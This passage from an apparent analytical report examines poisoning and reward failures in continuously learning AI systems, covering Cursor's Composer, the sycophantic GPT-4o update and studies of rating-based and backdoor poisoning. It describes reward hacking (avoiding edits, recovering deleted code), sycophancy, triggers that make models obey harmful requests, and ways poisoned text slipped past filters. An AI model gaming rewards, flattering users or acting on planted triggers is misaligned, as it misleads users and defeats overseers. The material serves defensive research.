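On the hard task, a broken call avoids the penalty that a valid attempt usually gets, as long as Cursor drops the example. Training can lead the model to make broken calls even if it doesn't understand this rule. A dropped example causes no update, but valid attempts at hard tasks mostly earn negative rewards, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all the model's possible outputs add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely. On the easy task, valid attempts earn positive rewards, so training makes broken calls less likely.

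Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples, which makes them the worst choice on both tasks. The original rule was in effect part of the reward, because Composer's own output determined which examples the rule removed. An operator might well adopt such a rule as a precaution against corrupted data, since it looks like ordinary data cleaning.

The other, less obvious failure arose because part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It got no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But according to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive to put off edits never reversed, and without a correction the rate of editing would have fallen "precipitously".

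A reward made up only of penalties would train a model to ask about every edit instead of making it. Suppose an edit scores 0 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, and a question scores 0. A model that is 95% sure the user will keep an edit would score −0.05 on average by making it, so asking is better. The same is true at any confidence below 100%, so training would move the model towards asking about everything. If a kept edit scored +0.5 instead, the same edit would score 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.425 on average, and asking would be better only when the chance of the user keeping the edit was below two thirds.

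A coding agent that asks questions and never edits is close to useless, even though each question may look reasonable and the service responds promptly. This is the closest to a loss of availability that Cursor has described, and it involved no attacker or false labels. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward function. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many of the affected checkpoints reached users before the change.

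Both are cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes this a bigger risk, because the model can exploit weaknesses in any part of the production system, including how it collects data. But they also think reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

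This argument is partly convincing. Simulation doesn't prevent the problem. During simulated training, Composer 2 began writing long chains of reasoning into code comments or using only the terminal, and Cursor added rewards to discourage these habits. While training Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks, Cursor found that the model had recovered deleted code from leftover files instead of writing it. But nobody outside the company had to use those versions.

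But the argument assumes that users' objections reach the training system in a usable form. Under its old rule, Cursor dropped examples with broken calls, and presumably users' complaints about them too. Long tasks make objections harder to use. Cursor explains in its account of Composer 2.5 that a single bad call among hundreds barely changes the reward for the whole task, so a poor overall result gives little idea of which step to correct. The company now adds feedback at the point of the mistake. Jackson and colleagues expect that as tasks get longer, users will respond less often but judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Those responses would be more informative, but an operator would wait longer to discover a problem.

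### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI updates its models on a much slower cycle. It put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and had released five major updates to the model by the start of May 2025, each after a new round of training. The last update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

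OpenAI trains the model on a weighted mixture of reward signals that reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen users' stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

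Giving users' ratings too much weight can be enough to make a model flatter people. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.66. If they make up more than 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, and the model learns to flatter. At 50%, for example, it leads by 0.75 to 0.70. This can happen without anyone giving a false rating, since people who pressed thumbs-up may really have liked the answer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on such short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT.

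OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had contributed to the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

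The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users would get it later that day.

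Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem, but for a "personality bug". The comparison is apt, though this was a mild loss of availability at most. ChatGPT kept answering, and the version had done well on tests of mathematics and coding. But people who wanted frank advice could no longer rely on it, and OpenAI withdrew that version.

The rollback was simple in one respect, because OpenAI had a single earlier version to return to and knew when the trouble had started. The bad version was fully deployed for about three days before the rollback began. A training loop that released a checkpoint every five hours would have produced about 14 in that time, each trained partly on users' reactions to the one before.

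### Ratings as a way to plant false facts

The users in these cases were honest, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with an ordinary account. The attacker can choose the prompt and rate the answers, but the model writes them. The attacker therefore writes a prompt that makes the model give a false answer some of the time, rates that answer up, and rates the true answer down.

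The researchers simulated this on a model with about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. They trained it on a mix of the attacker's ratings and ordinary ones. Most tests used 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The researchers planted claims about an animal that doesn't exist, false financial news, and a habit of writing code that skips a security check on internet connections. They then asked the model about these subjects without the attacker's prompts, having it either choose between two answers or write its own.

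| Planted content | Chose the false or insecure option | Produced it in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 65% (5% before the attack) | Went back to its earlier answers |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | Went back to its earlier answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

A model guessing at random between two options would pick the false one half the time, so the 65% for the invented animal shows only a moderate preference for the false option. A simpler version of the attack reached only 51%. The model had firmly rejected the animal's existence before the attack, so this is still a large change, but the model was far from fully accepting the false claim.

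The open-ended answers are the better guide to what users would experience, and the attack on facts had little effect on them. It failed with training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, even when up to 40% were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. A single user is unlikely to supply half of the ratings for a popular model. The attack on code was much more successful. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned.

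They obtained these results with a training method that uses separate up and down ratings. With another common method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, they report 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers. They call the effects comparable, but these figures are much lower than with the first method. Their tests covered only a few planted items and didn't include a commercial service, which may filter ratings in ways outsiders can't see.

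The most worrying result is that the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time when 100 poisoned ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned ratings than on their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues relate this to work on pretraining data by Alexandra Souly and others, who found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant (about 250 in their tests) as the training set grows.

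The attacker's share mattered for the request-length detector because every ordinary request pulled its centre back. But ordinary ratings do little to dilute a false claim about an imaginary animal, because hardly anybody rates answers about that animal and ratings on recipes or spreadsheets have no bearing on it. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation in terms of gradients, as a hypothesis.

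### Poison in successive stages of training

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in stages, training it first on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences between answers. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, asked whether poison in one stage could reinforce poison in another. Their attacks were integrity attacks, in which a trigger in a harmful request made the model comply when it would otherwise refuse.

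In the first stage, poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then reduced this rate to nearly zero, but results for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, show that this did not repair the model.

| Poisoned refusal examples, first stage | Poisoned preference pairs, second stage | Success of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
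| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The percentages in the first two columns refer to different data sets. The 0.5% in the third row was only about 22 examples, which made up a third of the poisoned data in the second stage.

The effect was stronger when the developer trained a separate reward model on people's preferences and used it to score the assistant's answers. Poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect alone, but combined with poison in the first stage, it made the trigger work again in the larger models, though not in the smallest one. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training had deactivated the earlier poison without removing it, and that testing each stage separately underestimates the risk.

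Each stage ran only once, on stored data, so this is not direct evidence about a live loop, though a live loop is a long series of such stages. Training on clean data may hide the effects of earlier poisoning, and the operator may take the model's normal behaviour as proof that it has recovered. Pang and colleagues' image classifier also looked normal until it collapsed.

### From wrong answers to an unusable model

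Most of this evidence concerns wrong facts and odd behaviour. None of the experiments tried to make a language model useless for everyone, and in both studies of deliberate poisoning the attacker wanted the model to keep working normally. Hillel and colleagues found almost no change on a short test of general knowledge, where the score fell only from 63.2% to 62.9% even when the attacker had direct access to the training data.

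A small number of ratings can plant a false claim about an obscure subject, probably because few other people rate answers on it. An attacker who wanted to make ChatGPT unhelpful would have to mark down ordinary good answers, which millions of other people also rate. The attacker's share of the ratings would then probably matter again, as it did for the detector. An outsider is therefore much more likely to corrupt one topic in a large shared model than to make the whole model unusable. This is an inference from small models and simple detectors, and large models might have weak points that take far fewer ratings to exploit.

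Unlike hostile users, an operator can easily affect all the training data. Cursor's rule about broken calls applied to every interaction, so all the data pushed the model in the same direction. OpenAI's choice of reward weights likewise applied to every conversation. In the cases that companies have made public, mistakes in the reward came closer to causing an outage than any experiment with hostile users did.

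An unchanged score on a general test also does not guarantee that a system still works. A coding agent that had learned to ask questions instead of editing could still answer multiple-choice questions correctly. To notice the failure, an operator has to measure whether the system still does its job, as Cursor did when it tracked how often Composer made an edit.

A narrow attack can still make a service unavailable if the operator withdraws it in response. A company that learned its coding assistant was leaving out a security check in 60% of relevant programs would probably stop using the assistant until someone fixed it. The developer might find the hundred ratings responsible, but it could not easily tell what else the same person had planted, or which of the past month's checkpoints was the first affected. The cautious choice would be to return to a version from before the attacker's first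 rating.

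## Comparison with poisoning of training data

Most experiments on data poisoning use a fixed training set, which a developer collects once and trains on before release. Some of their results also hold for systems that keep learning after release, but others depend on conditions that these systems don't meet.

| | Fixed training set | Continuously learning system |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker must act | Before the developer collects the data | At any time while the system is learning |
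| Whether the attacker sees the result and can adjust | Usually only after release, when it is too late | Often after each update |
| Whether order matters | Little, if the developer shuffles the data | A lot |
| Time for review | Weeks or months | Days, hours or none |
| How long the damage lasts | Until later training weakens it or a new model replaces this one | It may fade, stay or grow, depending on the feedback |
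| How the operator undoes it | Remove the bad records and train again | Return to an earlier checkpoint and clean the logs |

To poison a fixed training set, an attacker has to plant the data before the developer copies it. A web page that goes online a day later has no effect on a model trained on that copy. An attacker targeting a mail filter that learns every night has no such deadline and can try again the next day.

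The spammer can also send himself a test message in the morning, see which folder it reaches, and change the next batch. Not every live system provides this feedback. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that in federated learning, the model a phone uses is separate from the copy it trains. Someone who only uses the phone therefore learns nothing about the model in training. At Cursor, by contrast, users react to the same checkpoint that their reactions will change.

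Shuffling spreads poison evenly through a fixed set, so the attacker can't choose when the model trains on it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared evenly mixed poison with poison placed at the start or end of training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Evenly mixed poison worked best. Poison at the end also worked if there were at least 100 examples, but it mostly failed when the step size shrank during training. Poison at the start lost most of its effect after further training on clean data. With only 20 examples, though, poison worked better at the start than at the end, and the researchers have no good explanation for this. In a live system, an attacker can choose when to send the poison, and Pang and colleagues'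 attacker used the order of the data to prepare a sudden collapse.

The developer of a model trained on a fixed training set has more time to look for poison, although looking may not help much. The largest training set in the study by Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens, or roughly 200 billion words, which would take a person about 1,500 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. The extra time is more useful for testing the finished model at length before anyone depends on it. Cursor has to fit training and testing into five hours, and a model that adapts to each input as it arrives gets no test at all.

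Poisoned records in a fixed training set also stay in storage after the model is replaced, and the next model may train on them. The developer has to find them and pay for another training run. Rolling back a system that learns from live inputs costs much less, but its logs still contain the poison.

The operator of a live system has one advantage, a recent checkpoint for comparison. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a service whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never find out that it could have reached 85% without the attack. Comparing today's model with yesterday's would reveal a sudden drop of that size, but not one spread over a year.

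### How far 250 documents go

A common claim is that very few poisoned samples are enough for an attack to succeed, however large the training set. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, lists as a key finding that success depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. As evidence, it cites a study by Souly and colleagues, which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025.

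The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each size about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained three models for each combination of size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents (100, 250 or 500), for a total of 72.

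Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

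The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so a share about 22 times smaller did about the same damage.

But this is not availability poisoning in the sense used here, because the models wrote normal text without the trigger. People who never typed it would not have noticed anything. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them probably does little to weaken the conditional rule the models had learned. Honest ratings on other subjects seem to have had similarly little effect on the false news that Hillel and colleagues planted.

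The attack is probably easy only while its trigger is rare. If an attacker chose a common word to make the model fail more generally, ordinary documents would also contain that word, followed by sensible text, and would counteract the attack. An attacker could still do damage by putting a rare trigger phrase into emails or web pages that a model has to read, but the model would fail only on those texts.

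Other results support the distinction. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, a different backdoor, which switched its output from English to German. The poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models that learned to produce an attacker's payload when a trigger appeared. None of them produced the payload in response to one set of ordinary requests for computer commands after any stage of post-training. They were also as capable as models trained on clean data.

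The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the German backdoor to work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The equation they fitted to the Llama results implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They warn that other equations could fit the data as well.

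Later clean training weakened these backdoors, but the researchers didn't test this on the models trained with 250 documents. In Pythia, further training on ordinary text slowly reduced the German backdoor's success rate but didn't eliminate the effect. Training on examples of the correct behaviour, in which the model answered German questions in English, reduced the rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%, but not to zero. In Llama, 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought it close to zero.

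If a trigger stops working after clean training, that doesn't prove the poison is gone. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, a little more poison in the next stage revived such a trigger. The operator of a continuously learning system has to consider that possibility after every update.

### What it takes to damage everything

Experiments that try to lower accuracy on all inputs have had very different results. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) let an attacker add poisoned images equal to 3% of the clean training set. The attacker changed the images but kept their labels and had to anticipate how the victim would retrain. For ResNet-18, the image classifier that Pang and colleagues used, preparing the attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. The attack lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

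The same researchers, Lu, Kamath and Yu, built a stronger attack a year later in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). They first worked out the parameters of a bad model, then designed images that would lead training towards those parameters. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost. Poison amounts are relative to the clean data, so 100% means that half of the combined set was poisoned.

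| Model and data | Accuracy without poison | 2022 attack, 3% | 2023 attack, 3% | 2023 attack, 10% | 2023 attack, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, photographs in 10 classes | 95.0% | 5.5 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, small photographs in 200 classes | 66.7% | 4.4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| Linear classifier, handwritten digits | 92.4% | 2.8 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |

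The 2023 attack shows that the earlier figures understated the danger, but even with as many poisoned images as clean ones, ResNet-18 still classified about 77% of photographs correctly. Only the linear classifier came close to being useless. Part of the attack's effect came from images with values outside the normal range. Limiting the images to the range of the clean data halved the linear classifier's loss at 3%.

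They also derived a threshold. Training settles where the gradients of all the data cancel out, so to make a bad model the end point, the attacker needs

average gradient of the clean data + ε × average gradient of the poisoned data = 0

where ε is the amount of poison relative to the clean data. For a classifier like the spam filter in the first section, a single record can pull only so hard in the required direction. However extreme the record is, its contribution is at most about 0.28. If the clean data pull the other way with a strength of 0.14, the attacker needs ε to be at least 0.14/0.28, or 0.5, which means that a third of the combined set has to be poisoned. No cleverness in designing the records can get around this.

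The share of poisoned data needed to ruin a model depends on its loss function. In ordinary least-squares regression, which predicts a number and penalises the square of the error, an attacker can shift the predictions as far as they like with a single extreme record, so any share above zero can be enough. A live system that predicts delivery times this way could be much easier to ruin than one that sorts mail, unless its operator caps extreme values.

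When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled digits to a fixed training set as it had correct ones, two neural networks lost no more than 0.1 points of accuracy. Yet in Liu and Ditzler's experiments on continual learning, mislabelled examples that made up 1% of the later data roughly halved accuracy on an earlier digit task. The experiments differ in several ways, but timing probably explains much of the gap. In the fixed set, correct examples of the same digits were present throughout training and outweighed the false ones, whereas the continual learner had moved on to other tasks and had only imperfect, generated examples of the old one to counter the false labels.

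Newer work on language models also finds that general damage depends on the share of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The increase in perplexity, relative to a model trained on clean text alone, roughly followed

increase ≈ C × ε^a

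where C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training. They proved that if the loss changes smoothly with the amount of poison, a should normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Their proposed explanation, which involves rare but influential examples, allows exponents below 2. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a tenth of the poison would still do about a third of the damage. Small shares may therefore matter more than the smooth theory predicts. But for any positive exponent, 250 documents do less general damage as the training set grows, unlike the backdoor.

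Poisoning aimed at a model's opinions may fall somewhere in between. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests poison planted in public discussions to make a model favour one of two named entities. Without poison, a model with 65 million parameters chose that entity 55.3% of the time. This rose to 58.3% when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%, so a hundred times as much poison had about six times the effect. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and less than 15% in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The tests don't separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from that of their share, since both rise together when the training set stays the same size.

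### How many devices a real attacker controls

Federated learning is closer to a live system, because devices keep sending updates every round. Earlier studies of attacks on it usually assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the participants. For Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker could corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of devices. Taking full control of a device, so that it sends any update the attacker chooses, is harder, and they put that limit at 0.01%. For the keyboard, that would still be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million in hardware alone at their estimate of $25 for a cheap phone.

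At these levels, the attacks usually did little. The researchers simulated a system that simply averages the updates it receives. On the same ten classes of photographs, corrupted data on 0.1% of devices lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and full control of 0.01% of devices lowered it to 82.9%. On a set of shopping records, full control of 0.01% of devices lowered accuracy more, from 85.4% to 76.4%. When the system also limited the size of each update, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in these realistic conditions.

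The result for plain averaging is less reassuring for a live system than it looks, because Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round. That measure suits a developer who can keep the best version, but people who use a live system get the current one. The researchers also say that a single device under an attacker's full control stops a plain averaging system from learning any further once the server selects that device.

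Suppose the server picks 25 devices at random in each round and the attacker controls 0.01% of all devices. The chance of picking one of the attacker's devices is only about 0.25% per round, but over 5,000 rounds the expected number of such picks is 12.5, so at least one is almost certain. The server may never pick one if training lasts a limited time, but it eventually will if the model never stops learning.

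Limits on updates seem to stay effective longer. In a 5,000-round run in which an attacker fully controlled 0.1% of devices, two rules that discard unusual updates prevented any loss of accuracy, and a simple cap on update size kept the loss below five points.

These percentages also rest on the assumption that the operator has already dealt with fake participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix that before using federated learning. Many services that learn from clicks or ratings let anyone sign up, and Bursztein describes an active market in accounts, so 0.1% is not a safe upper limit for those services.

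### Diluting 250 bad records

Suppose an attacker has 250 bad records. They would make up 0.0025% of a fixed training set of 10 million records but 5% of a live batch of 5,000, a share 2,000 times as large.

How much this matters depends on the step size. Suppose each live update moves the model a tenth of the way towards where training on that batch alone would take it. If training on the poisoned batch alone would take the model 5% of the way to the attacker's goal, one update moves it 0.5% of the way. Each clean batch then removes a tenth of the remaining damage. After 10 clean batches, the model is 0.17% of the way to the goal, and after 50 it is 0.0026% of the way. Training on the fixed set, with the same simple averaging, would leave it 0.0025% of the way there.

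The live attack therefore has a much larger effect at its peak, but that effect falls to the level of the other attack after only about 50 clean batches, or a little over ten days at five hours per batch. To hold the model at 5%, the attacker would have to supply 250 bad records in every batch. Over 2,000 batches, that is 500,000 records, which is also 5% of 10 million. In this model, lasting general damage takes no fewer bad records with live learning, but the attacker can concentrate the damage in a particular week.

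An operator who retrained the model from scratch on each batch alone would not have this protection. Poison would make up 5% of the data throughout training, which is between the shares at which ResNet-18 lost 13.7 and 16.4 points in the 2023 attack.

The calculation doesn't apply to a backdoor with a rare trigger, because clean records wouldn't pull the model back in the same way. A large share of the live batch could even be a disadvantage for a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that poison packed densely into a few batches needed more samples to work, perhaps because the model has to take several steps in a row on poisoned data. When every example in a batch of 1,024 was poisoned, the German backdoor took about four updates, or some 4,000 examples, to work well. An attacker with 250 records would probably do better to put one in each of 250 batches. An operator is much less likely to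 notice poison that makes up 0.02% of each batch than 5%.

### Which results apply to live learning

Whether ordinary data contradict the poison is the most useful question to carry over from fixed training sets, because it affects how much poison an attacker needs. When ordinary data do contradict it, as with the linear classifier or the request-length detector, the attacker needs a substantial share of the data. Otherwise, a roughly constant number of samples may be enough, however much ordinary data there is.

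The effect of step size should also carry over to systems that keep learning. When Souly and colleagues made the steps 16 times larger for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate fell from 90 to 20.

A live system may learn from only a few thousand records at a time, so it lacks the protection that comes from a huge training set. The finding that neural networks tolerate wrong labels also does not apply, at least for skills that appear only rarely in current data. For example, a service can have good labels for today's mail and almost none for the tax forms that arrive once a year.

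None of these experiments shows how many samples it takes to plant a backdoor in a large language model that keeps training on its users' reactions. The 250 documents contained text that the attacker had written in full, whereas a user of such a system often controls only the prompt and the rating, which could make the attack harder. But a user can also see the model's answers after each update and try again, which nobody could do in the 72 training runs.

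It is also unclear how much general damage a persistent attacker who controlled 1% or 5% of the live data could do to a large model. The image classifiers in these studies are small. Halder and colleagues corrupted text at random, whereas an attacker would choose the text that did the most harm, so their figures may be closer to the damage a faulty data pipeline would do.

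## Insiders and honest mistakes

An outsider usually controls only a small share of the stream, but the people who run the learning loop can change all of it, on purpose or by mistake. An engineer can alter every record in a batch with one line of code.

### Who can change the loop

For each group with this kind of access, the table gives a deliberate act and an accident with roughly the same effect.

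| Role | Part of the loop | Deliberate act | Accident with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters and moderators | Label or reward | Mark good answers as bad | Misread a new guideline and mark good answers as bad |
| Data engineers | Input, and the matching of inputs to labels | Pair inputs with the wrong labels | Sort one column of a table but not the other |
| People who set rewards, filters and step sizes | Label or reward, selection, update | Raise the step size until training breaks down | Type 1 instead of 0.1 |
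| People who approve releases | Check, release | Release a model that failed its tests | Test one checkpoint and release another |
| Suppliers and large customers with trusted data | Input, sometimes label | Send false records | Send test records as if they were real |
| AI agents with engineers' permissions | Any part the permissions cover | Delete good records on an attacker's hidden instructions | Delete good records while tidying up the logs |

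A single rater can do the least damage. If 200 raters label equal numbers of answers, a dishonest one supplies 0.5% of the labels, while a badly worded guideline can spoil the work of all 200. A rater paid per answer may also give bad labels without malice or misunderstanding, by clicking the first option every time to finish sooner.

A wrong step size affects every update. In the first section, one false report raised a filter's estimate of the probability that an invoice was spam from 0.20 to 0.36 at a step size of 0.1. At a step size of 1, the same report raises each of the ten word weights by 0.8 and their sum by 8, so the estimate jumps to 0.999. If the next user marks the invoice as legitimate, it falls to 0.03. The estimate depends almost entirely on the latest report, and it would swing like this even if every report were honest.

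People who approve releases can't change the parameters, but they decide whether the damage reaches users. OpenAI made an honest mistake of this kind when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Cursor's rule about broken calls was an honest mistake in reward design.

An operator may check data from suppliers and large customers less strictly than a stranger's, even though these partners are also outside the company. Former employees accused Kaspersky Lab of a trick that would have abused this sort of trust between antivirus firms, but the company denied the accusation.

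AI agents are the newest group. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting advanced models from tampering, lists misaligned AI agents among the main threats, alongside nation-states, insiders and terrorist organisations. Misaligned agents pursue goals their developers didn't intend. An agent without such goals can also do damage by following instructions that an outsider has hidden in a file. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the access logs may show only the engineer's name.

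Banerjee and Aarne call deliberately degrading a model "model sabotage". They consider it relatively easy to detect with benchmarks and performance monitoring, and they doubt that attackers would currently put large resources into it, because AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development. Their argument about resources applies better to governments than to employees, since someone who already has access to the training system needs few resources and may act on a private grievance.

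### What is known about insiders

TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, has accused an intern of doing this. According to Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, ByteDance confirmed on 19 October 2024 that the intern had disrupted the training of one of its AI models and that it had dismissed the intern in August. The South China Morning Post reports that the intern worked in the company's advertising technology team. In Futurism's translation, ByteDance said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, but that this had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large models. ByteDance reported the intern to industry associations and the intern's university.

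Rumours online went much further. In the version Yicai relays, the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources, used malware connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to insert broken code, and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called that figure exaggerated but didn't publish its own. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* cites the Chinese outlet Jiemian for the claim that the company's machine learning team had trouble finding the source of the disruption. This claim is second-hand but plausible, since a training run can fail for many ordinary reasons and an intern's code would be only one possible cause.

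Most of what is known comes from ByteDance, which had good reason to play down the damage. Even in the worst account, the intern tampered with code in a research project. Nobody has claimed that false data entered a model that was learning from its users.

The Poison Fountain campaign attacks AI systems through their training data. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project launched in early January 2026 and asks website owners to hide links in their pages. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI training, follow the links to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's website says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

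That claim rests on one unnamed source, and a campaign like this looks more impressive if its members are insiders. Even if the claim is true, the method doesn't require inside access, because anyone with a website can take part. Employees might know how their companies filter web data and could design the code to get past the filters, but Landymore doesn't report that this happened.

Attackers may not need inside knowledge. TechRadar points out that AI companies filter, clean and review their data long before training, which makes poisoning hard. However, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code samples passed a public pipeline for selecting training code, compared with 95.0% of real source code, even though 66.5% of the samples contained invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic. The researchers' explanation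 is that such pipelines judge a document's format without checking whether its content is correct. They found the same weakness with crawler tarpits, anti-AI tools that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of tarpit text passed the filters, but 91.9% did once the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph.

Zhang and colleagues also traced 564 documents in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers draw on, to three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit and that served the output of tarpits or of Poison Fountain. Comparing this number with the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues would be misleading. Buggy code is mixed with an enormous amount of working code, so its share of the data probably matters, and 564 documents are a tiny share of a web archive.

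Neither ByteDance nor Poison Fountain is a proven case of an insider poisoning a live learning stream, and there may be no public case. The lack of one would be only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A company that caught an employee might handle it quietly, and one that never caught anybody would probably record the damage as a bug.

### Bugs that become training data

Accidents are better documented. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google checks the data that go into its models, several petabytes a day for hundreds of product teams. Its motivating example is a system that trains on new data every day and logs the inputs it receives in service as future training data. While tidying up some code, an engineer accidentally sets one input to −1 for part of the data. The model keeps running but makes somewhat worse predictions,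 and the system logs the faulty records and later trains on them.

Spammers often send from new addresses, so a mail filter might use the age of the sender's address as evidence. Such a filter could fail in this way if the service that looks up the age breaks and half of all messages arrive with an age of −1. Spam and legitimate mail then share that value, and the filter gives the wrong score to a good deal of mail until it learns that −1 is not evidence either way. If the operator replaces the missing values with a typical age instead, the input becomes less informative and training tends to reduce its weight. Repairing the lookup restores the correct ages, but the weight stays low until the filter has trained on enough good records.

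The errors that Breck and colleagues worry about are easy to make because the engineer who changes the code may never see the model. Ordinary software tests may not catch them, because the program still runs and −1 is a valid number.

### Unity's bad data

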